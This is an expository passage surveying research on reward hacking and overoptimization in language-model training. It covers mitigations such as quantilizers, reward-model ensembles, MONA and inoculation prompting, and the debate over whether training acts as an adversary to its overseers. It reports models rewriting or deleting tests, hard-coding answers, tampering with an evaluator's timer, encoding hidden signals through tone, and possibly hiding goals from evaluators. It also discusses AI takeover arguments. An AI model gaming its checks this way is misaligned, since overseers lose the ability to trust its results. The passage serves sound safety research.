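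Another measure caps how much any output's probability can grow. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an imagined agent that maximizes its stock market winnings, even if doing so causes a crash.

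A quantilizer makes an output at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know which outputs are harmful or where the evaluator is wrong. In the example where the exploit is shorter than the honest solutions and always wins selection, a quantilizer with q = 10% returns the exploit 0.1% of the time and an honest solution 99.9% of the time. Best-of-10 has the same tenfold cap but returns an honest solution only 89.2% of the time, because sometimes all ten attempts fail. The quantilizer needs more samples, for instance 1,000 attempts with a random choice among the best 100.

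The cap also applies to good outputs. If the base policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 10% solves it at most once in 1,000. Making q small enough for the quantilizer to solve it reliably would remove most of the protection.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of training instead. They found that the main directions of the parameter updates changed much more in runs that learned to hack than in clean runs. When they confined the gradients to directions taken from a clean reference, models learning mathematics took longer to exploit shortcuts and kept more of their ability at the task. However, a developer who doesn't know about a flaw may have trouble finding a clean reference.

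### Repairing the evaluator during training

When a policy samples an exploit, it also gives people a chance to see it and correct the evaluator. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a reward model that learned from comparisons between short video clips of the agents' behaviour. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, and when they collected them all at the start, the agents did poorly. In the game *Pong*, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, which didn't cover the situations the policy later reached.

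In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took finished reward models from successful runs on nine games, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model was still learning. The new agents' predicted reward climbed while their game scores collapsed. Agents trained with a frozen model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games.

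Each frozen model had already helped train one successful agent, so more data at the start might not have been enough. The new agents probably explored differently and reached situations that no one had labelled. When labelling continued, the annotator could rate an exploit lower once it appeared regularly in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during online training, especially when labels were noisy.

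In most of these experiments, the annotator was a program that knew the true game score. Human annotators did worse in some games, partly because they tried to guide the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a useful direction. The resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

Whether repair keeps pace with an exploit depends on how soon someone notices it. The largest labelling budget in the Atari experiments was 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips, about 0.7% of the 50 million steps in a run. Under the natural gradient, the exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 outputs takes 9.2 units of time to reach half of all outputs. People who read 200 outputs have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once when its share reaches 1.5%, about 4.2 units before it reaches half. That may be enough time if they recognize the exploit, but in the experiments by Wen and colleagues,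 people accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training than before.

Automated reviewers can read far more outputs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, introduces Dynalize, a system in which a language model periodically reads rollouts and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. The habits spread to most responses, and even to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. With Dynalize, training could continue for longer and produced better models.

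Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found, and Dynalize still helped afterwards. One round of retraining was evidently not enough, perhaps because new exploits replaced the old ones. The Qwen team's and OpenAI's models likewise found new exploits after developers had blocked the first ones. An automated reviewer may also share the reward model's blind spots.

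### Discounting unreliable scores

A pessimistic evaluator lowers scores that are uncertain. One way to find uncertain scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of overrating an output, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000. If they all learned the same bias and so overrate the same outputs, the chance is still 10%.

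In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and in some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

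With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, the two pessimistic methods showed no overoptimization. The plain average led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, since one badly mistaken model could still raise it. With policy-gradient training, pessimism reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate it, which noticeably reduced performance.

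Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. Their reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but scored the outputs of optimized policies differently. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately as well as fine-tuned separately. On a summarization task, summaries chosen by best-of-n selection beat the starting model's 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

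Policies still found several exploits even with the more varied ensembles. About 8% of the responses in one preference dataset contained lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the policy's answers did. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the chance of errors. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to these features, so disagreement between them could not be used to detect the exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way when a policy moves far from their training data.

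*From Curiosity to Caution* looks for unfamiliar outputs instead of disagreement. It trains a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features, and subtracts the prediction error from the score. This reverses the curiosity bonus. The researchers trained the predictor on responses to school mathematics problems and then tested it on those problems and on unrelated reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a small Llama model:

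| Selection by | School maths, best n | School maths, n = 512 | Other reasoning, best n | Other reasoning, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on mathematics tasks. On the other reasoning tasks, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse there. Such a penalty can also reject an unusual but excellent answer, and it offers little protection against an exploit that the base policy already produces often.

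InferenceTimePessimism, the selection method of Huang and colleagues, uses a χ² penalty. It multiplies each output's base probability by (R − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. This multiplier grows linearly with the reward, whereas the KL penalty's grows exponentially. In the earlier example, where an exploit has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and is the only output to earn reward, this method returns the exploit 0.11% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 69% under the KL penalty. If the only rewarded output were an honest solution with a base probability of 20%, both methods would return it almost every time.

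In theory, the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n lowered accuracy, the method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n did. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though Huang and colleagues used the best β for each.

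### Changing what the reward reinforces

An exploit does little lasting harm if training doesn't reinforce it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied coding tasks in which a model could rewrite the tests. Without any prompting, the model tried to rewrite them and failed, went back to solving problems honestly, and later rewrote them successfully. A developer who checked during the honest phase would have been falsely reassured. The researchers used the model's hidden states to score how strongly each rollout relied on a shortcut, then reduced the advantage of hacking rollouts before each update, which suppressed the hacking. But the score is itself a kind of evaluator, and a rollout with an undetected exploit would keep its full advantage.

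A related method, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), acts after training. It changes a coding agent's activations only when they pass a threshold along a direction associated with hacking, which is meant to reduce cheating with little effect on the agent's other abilities. Directions found in coding tasks also worked on exploits in ordinary language. The method doesn't change the weights, so the learned tendency remains if someone runs the model without the intervention.

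Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent exploits that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later, so when an exploit succeeds, training also reinforces the steps that prepared it. MONA gives each action only its immediate reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the results. The model can still learn long plans if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

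In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. The tests had to be correct but didn't have to cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which a trivial program could pass. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on better tests that it never saw. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. Both versions tried the exploit during training, so MONA did better because it didn't reinforce the first step, writing the easy tests, and not because the model explored less.

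In another test, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. MONA prevented this. But the hidden signals returned when approval for the rewrite came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision. Approval based on outcomes is easy to automate, but it again rewards the model for rewrites that influence the later decision.

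MONA doesn't stop exploits that take one step, such as a program that stores the expected answers. It also prevents a model from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, but think it may be useful when people can no longer judge a model's plans by their results.

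Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from exploits when training still rewards some of them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. In some runs, they added an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that would work only on that test. They then tested the models on new problems without the instruction. Models trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems than models trained without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, although every training example was an exploit.

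A likely explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the cheating, so training doesn't need to make the model more inclined to cheat in general. In three other tasks, the method also reduced flattery, toxic language and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions usually gave better protection when they made the original model misbehave more. But small wording changes could matter a lot. In the flattery task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

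Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues made a similar change to the prompt in reinforcement learning, and it limited wider misbehaviour but not the exploits. If anything, asking for an exploit should make the policy sample it sooner.

The protection may also be narrower than it appears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a system prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work found that this prompt reduced misbehaviour in standard tests. But the inoculated model still gave misaligned answers under various other system prompts, including harmless ones. A developer who tested it only without a system prompt could miss this.

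## Does choosing its own inputs make training an adversary of its overseers?

All of these measures leave some exploits in place. The remaining ones would stay about as rare as they were at the start if training reached them only by chance, but if training behaved like an attacker, it would find them and keep using them. Researchers were debating which description is more accurate before most of the experiments described so far took place.

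### The comparison with computer security

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that training is not like an attacker. Pope was replying to an interview with MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky, who wants AI developers to think like computer security engineers and assume that someone clever is looking for every flaw. Pope writes that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if an alignment technique gives a model good values 99% of the time, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of the model's parameters) won't adapt to make the technique fail more often. The adversaries that chatbots do face are users who write prompts to make them misbehave.

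Pope argues that the way to prevent bad behaviour is to avoid rewarding it. People come to like ice cream because eating it triggers reward circuits in the brain, and someone who never got that reward wouldn't acquire the taste. Pope admits this is hard to apply to AI, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

That difficulty matters a great deal when the 99% describes an evaluator. Suppose 1 in 10,000 outputs from the base policy is an exploit, and the evaluator rejects 99% of these. The accepted exploits make up only 1 in a million outputs, but a large run will still sample some. If the evaluator accepts 1% of exploits at random, no kind of exploit gets much reward. But if it always accepts one particular kind, training can make that kind common, especially on tasks where honest attempts fail. The evaluator will then accept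 nearly every exploit the policy produces. Its rejection rate for exploits will have fallen from 99% to almost zero, although neither the evaluator nor gradient descent has changed.

Pope's 99% instead describes how often a whole training run succeeds. Failed runs become more common only if developers select for them, which they could do by accident. Suppose a developer trains 20 models with a technique that fails 1% of the time, and releases the one with the best test results. There is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 is a failure. If failures do best on the tests, that is also the chance of releasing one. Pope suggests having models from different runs check each other and searching for inputs on which they behave differently. This could expose a failure in one run, but not a flaw that all the runs share, like the biases that reward-model ensembles missed.

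In *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Nora Belrose also point out that training can adjust every parameter of a model directly, which nobody can do with a person's brain. They argue that if a model were secretly plotting against its developers, gradient descent would tend to take apart the circuits behind the plot and reuse them for something that improves performance. Steven Byrnes (2023) objected in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose saw no reason to expect the human reward system to erase every such desire.

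Nate Soares, also of MIRI, criticized the essay in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. Soares doubted that theories and simulations could show how a model would behave once it had a real chance to subvert humanity, and warned that developers might not survive a mistake to try again. Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the essay's description of AIs as "white boxes", which meant that training can directly change a model's inner workings, not that people understand them.

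Training's direct control over the model's circuits helps only when the score is right. Circuits that support a plot against the overseers waste capacity if the plot earns nothing, so training can raise the score by reusing them for something else. But the same updates strengthen circuits that support an exploit, because the exploit raises the score.

### Models that don't aim for a high score

Turner's argument about rewards that a policy never samples concerns the training process. Two other essays Turner wrote in 2022 consider what a trained model might aim for, using the example of two children. The first wants to work hard at school, and the second wants to do whatever their mother would judge to be hard work. At first they behave alike. As they grow cleverer, the second child has a reason to look for mistakes in the mother's judgement, while the first gains nothing from them. For instance,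 if the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, she may rate plans that involve the teacher too highly, and the second child will start spending more time near the teacher.

Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent model, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the model. Turner therefore advises against building models that aim for high evaluations. On this view, evaluators have exploitable flaws, but a capable model won't necessarily look for them.

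The argument doesn't rule out exploits during training, and Turner says it isn't about scoring a model's behaviour to train it. A training update reinforces a high-scoring program whether the model was trying to fool the tests or made an honest mistake.

In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) questions how far developers can rely on a model not to use an exploit that would increase its reward. If deceiving the evaluator sometimes earns more than honesty, a model can stay honest throughout training only if gradient descent keeps missing the higher reward. Cotra would want to see researchers correctly predict such misses many times before relying on one. Besides deceiving people, a model could also exploit the computers that calculate and record the reward, which probably have security holes.

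Turner's point about unsampled rewards explains why gradient descent might miss a higher reward. But this explanation applies less as models become able to find exploits within ordinary rollouts, as the Qwen coding agents did.

One participant in the forum discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* distinguished models that predict from agents that plan. The participant argued that a language model trained only to predict text has no planning module, so its developers need to worry only about hostile users. But the participant couldn't think of a reinforcement learning design for a powerful agent that didn't use search. Language models trained to complete long tasks now fall between these two descriptions. Developers first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward whatever sequences of actions the evaluator scores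 highly.

### Flaws that a simple optimizer can reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, lists reasons to expect that sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone. Several of them concern evaluators:

- People who rate outputs make systematic mistakes. A model that predicts their ratings accurately has learned the mistakes as well, so maximizing the predicted rating favours outputs that trigger them.
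- A high reward doesn't prove that an output was good, because deceiving or replacing the people who give the reward also produces a high reward.
- Training a model against a detector of bad thoughts leads partly to better thoughts and partly to bad thoughts that are harder to detect.
- A problem that developers have patched may return when the system becomes more capable.

Yudkowsky also notes that the world corrects a model's false predictions but not behaviour that scores well in training and goes wrong elsewhere. Similarly, exploration can correct an agent's estimate of the reward but not the reward itself.

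Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares relies on parables and vague theory rather than evidence. This criticism is fair for the step from a flawed reward to human extinction, which no experiment has tested. It is weaker against the narrower claims about evaluators, which have support from experiments such as the one by Wen and colleagues.

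None of this requires the training algorithm to be clever. The research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, writes that the adversary might in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", meaning stochastic gradient descent. It considers a main model that developers train or check with the help of a second model, such as a reward model. The risk depends on how able the main model is to exploit its helper and on how strongly the process favours doing so. These are some of FAR.AI's own subjective ratings:

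| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

When training uses a learned reward model, exploiting that model raises the reward that training maximizes. Imitation learning rewards only matching the demonstrations, and the closest thing to reward hacking there is overfitting to them. An audit gives the main model no training signal, but developers create some pressure to exploit the audit when they use its results to stop a training run or change its settings. They create the same kind of pressure when they pick one of 20 models by its test results.

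FAR.AI's main evidence comes from Go. Its researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a strong Go program, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human, and the attack still worked when KataGo used up to 10 million search steps per move. Training rewarded wins whether they came from playing better Go or from exploiting a weakness in KataGo, and the program learned to exploit a weakness.

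This resembles reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model, with KataGo in the evaluator's place. But the researchers chose KataGo as a target and trained the attacker only to defeat it. In most training, evaluators also reward honest work, which is usually far more common than exploits at the start. The Go result is therefore good evidence that a simple optimizer can find flaws in a very strong system, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training will find them.

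### Generated faces

A disagreement about pictures of faces depended on the difference between producing typical examples of something and producing whatever scores highest. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If a description of them left out boredom, the best possible future by that description might repeat one perfect moment forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators don't leave out noses. Grace shows eight unselected faces from a website of generated portraits, and almost none of the site's faces look blatantly unusual. An AI that learned human values from plenty of data might likewise make only small mistakes.

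Soares was unconvinced and asked to see the image that the system would rate as most face-like. Other researchers disagreed about what his request meant. The website's images came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator judges whether an image is a real photograph. One researcher set all the generator's random numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary human face. Soares's defenders said the right test was to alter an image until a discriminator or face detector gave it the highest possible score, and they expected the result to look strange and inhuman.

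Grace's defenders asked why this mattered if nobody generates faces that way. The reply was that people avoid the method because they know it gives unrealistic images, which shows the danger of connecting a powerful optimizer to a model that is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Each point is right about a different kind of system. Grace's comparison fits a model trained to imitate good plans, while Soares's better fits one rewarded for plans that an evaluator scores highly. The mice with cat-like textures that Clark and colleagues produced are an example of the second case.

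The brain's face detectors may have the same weakness. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) studied primate neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, but also somewhat to clocks, fruit and single eyes. They used an algorithm to evolve images that strongly activated these neurons, and people judged the images to be distinct from real faces.

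Neither side made much of the fact that the generator in Grace's example also trains against an evaluator, on images it produced itself, yet its faces come out ordinary. They do so because the discriminator keeps training too. If it mistakes a strange image for a photograph, that image becomes a labelled fake in a later round, and the label is always correct because the source of every image is known. One participant predicted that the faces would turn strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, which would match what Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models in Atari games. For most tasks, however, correct labels take effort to obtain. People are also much better at judging faces than at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well.

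### Between sampling and maximizing

The KL penalty connects these two operations. The best policy under it multiplies each image's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. When β is very large, this is ordinary sampling. As β approaches zero, it becomes pure maximization of the score. Suppose strange images make up 1 in a trillion of the generator's outputs and score 1, while ordinary faces score 0:

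| Method | Share of strange images |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the generator | 1 in a trillion |
| Best of 1,000 samples | 1 in a billion |
| Best policy with β = 0.1 | 1 in 45 million |
| Best policy with β = 0.03 | 99.7% |
| Pure maximization | 100% |

Ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset belongs near the top of the table because it trains the model to match the frequencies in the data. Best-of-n belongs further down, by a factor of at most n, and long reinforcement learning runs with a weak penalty can be further down still.

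Even so, a long run may not reach the bottom of the table. If a policy-gradient run kept producing strange images at its starting rate, it would have only a 0.002% chance of sampling one in 20 million draws. To reach them, it would need a path through less strange images that score slightly better than ordinary faces. Such a path is more likely to exist with a smooth detector than with a pass-or-fail test. So how closely reinforcement learning resembles maximization depends on both the objective and the outputs the policy can reach.

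### Two forms of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four types in 2018, two of which match the competing views of training. In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it normally does. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure to pursue its own goal.

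The strange faces are an extremal case. The fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured with best-of-n sampling is also mostly extremal, because drawing more samples from a fixed model doesn't give any agent a new goal. An employee who books false orders to meet a sales target is an adversarial case, because the employee wants the bonus and knows what the target is for.

Extremal errors and an agent with its own goal require different remedies. A penalty on unfamiliar outputs protects against extremal errors because those errors lie far from the evaluator's training data, but an agent that understood the penalty could choose an exploit that looked familiar. More labels also help with extremal errors if the labels are right, but an agent with its own goal might behave well whenever it expected someone to label its work.

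A single training run can move from one type to the other. A policy might first find an exploit by chance in an unusual part of the task, and later learn to recognize the evaluator and plan around it. The first exploit wouldn't show that the model had a hostile goal, but reinforcing it could help produce a model that is harder to oversee.

### Four tests of an adversary

Someone attacking a bank's fraud checks would concentrate on the weak points, change tactics after a repair, study how the checks work and do all this for a purpose of their own. The training algorithm and the model that it produces meet these tests to different degrees:

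| What an attacker does | The training algorithm | The trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrates on weak points | Yes, when a sampled exploit earns more than the alternatives | Yes, in some cases |
| Adapts after a repair | Yes, if the policy can sample another exploit | Yes, in some cases |
| Models the defender | Hardly at all | Yes, in some cases |
| Pursues its own goal | No | Disputed |

Policy-gradient training can concentrate on an evaluator's weak points even if the model doesn't intend to exploit them, because it reinforces a sampled exploit on tasks where honest attempts fail. But when a more common honest solution gets the same score, nothing in particular makes training favor the exploit, whereas a human attacker would choose the exploit deliberately. In Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, training did not favor exploits over such honest solutions.

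Training can also adapt to repairs without any intent. When developers fix a flaw, the exploit that used it stops earning reward, and updates begin to favour other behaviour that still earns it. If the policy samples at random, however, each repair tends to delay the next exploit for longer than the previous repair did, because the remaining exploits are usually rarer. A clever attacker wouldn't face such growing delays. This supports Pope's view that gradient descent doesn't fight back, and it gives developers a reason to keep making repairs.

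Models that know a lot about software don't search this blindly. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models found a new way to communicate within days of losing their old one. FAR.AI warns that a model may exploit its reward model faster than people can supply corrections, or may learn to deceive those people. Participants in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagreed about whether repairs could keep up. The essay argued that techniques don't have to last from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4, because developers only need to handle the change from each model to the next. One critic compared this to protecting a house from a very intelligent thief. A wall or a chest of fake gold may work for a while, but the developers keep making the thief more intelligent. Which side is right depends on how much more capable each model is than the last, and whether developers notice new exploits before the next model arrives.

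The training algorithm hardly models the defender. It receives scores, and some versions train a network to predict them, but only to make the updates less noisy. The policy can learn much more about the defender. For example, o3 needed detailed knowledge of how METR's evaluator worked to tamper with the timer. Models pick up much of this knowledge from ordinary text about programming. Honest programmers have it too, since writing code that passes a test involves knowing what the test checks, so the knowledge alone isn't evidence of hostility. How much a model can learn also depends on its access. FAR.AI distinguishes between knowing roughly how a helper works, being able to query it, and having its weights and source code.

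The two sides differ most on whether training gives a model a goal of its own. They agree that the training objective doesn't automatically become the model's goal. Pope argues that a language model predicts text without wanting to, much as water flows to the lowest point but never digs a lakebed deeper to sink further. Yudkowsky likewise argues that training on a score doesn't make a model pursue that score in new situations, just as evolution didn't make people try to have as many descendants as possible. But Yudkowsky expects a highly capable model to end up with some other unintended goal, and perhaps to hide it. Pope thinks such a hidden optimizer is unlikely, because the argument for it relies on bad analogies with evolution and unproven claims about what gradient descent favours. Pope also sees few ways for a hidden optimizer to influence its own training.

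The wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment is evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since it appeared to meet all four tests. But it occurred less reliably in the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction, and a change to the training prompt largely prevented it, so exploiting an evaluator doesn't by itself turn a model against its overseers.

In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant in the discussion cited models' tendency to make their work look successful as a sign that training teaches them to pursue the appearance of success. Another replied that newer models are less likely than earlier ones to delete failing tests to get a passing result, which suggests that developers can shift a model's preferences towards real success. But a model that pursued only passing results would also stop deleting tests once its evaluators started to check for it. To separate the two explanations,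 developers would have to observe the model when deleting a test would still be rewarded and it has no reason to expect a check.
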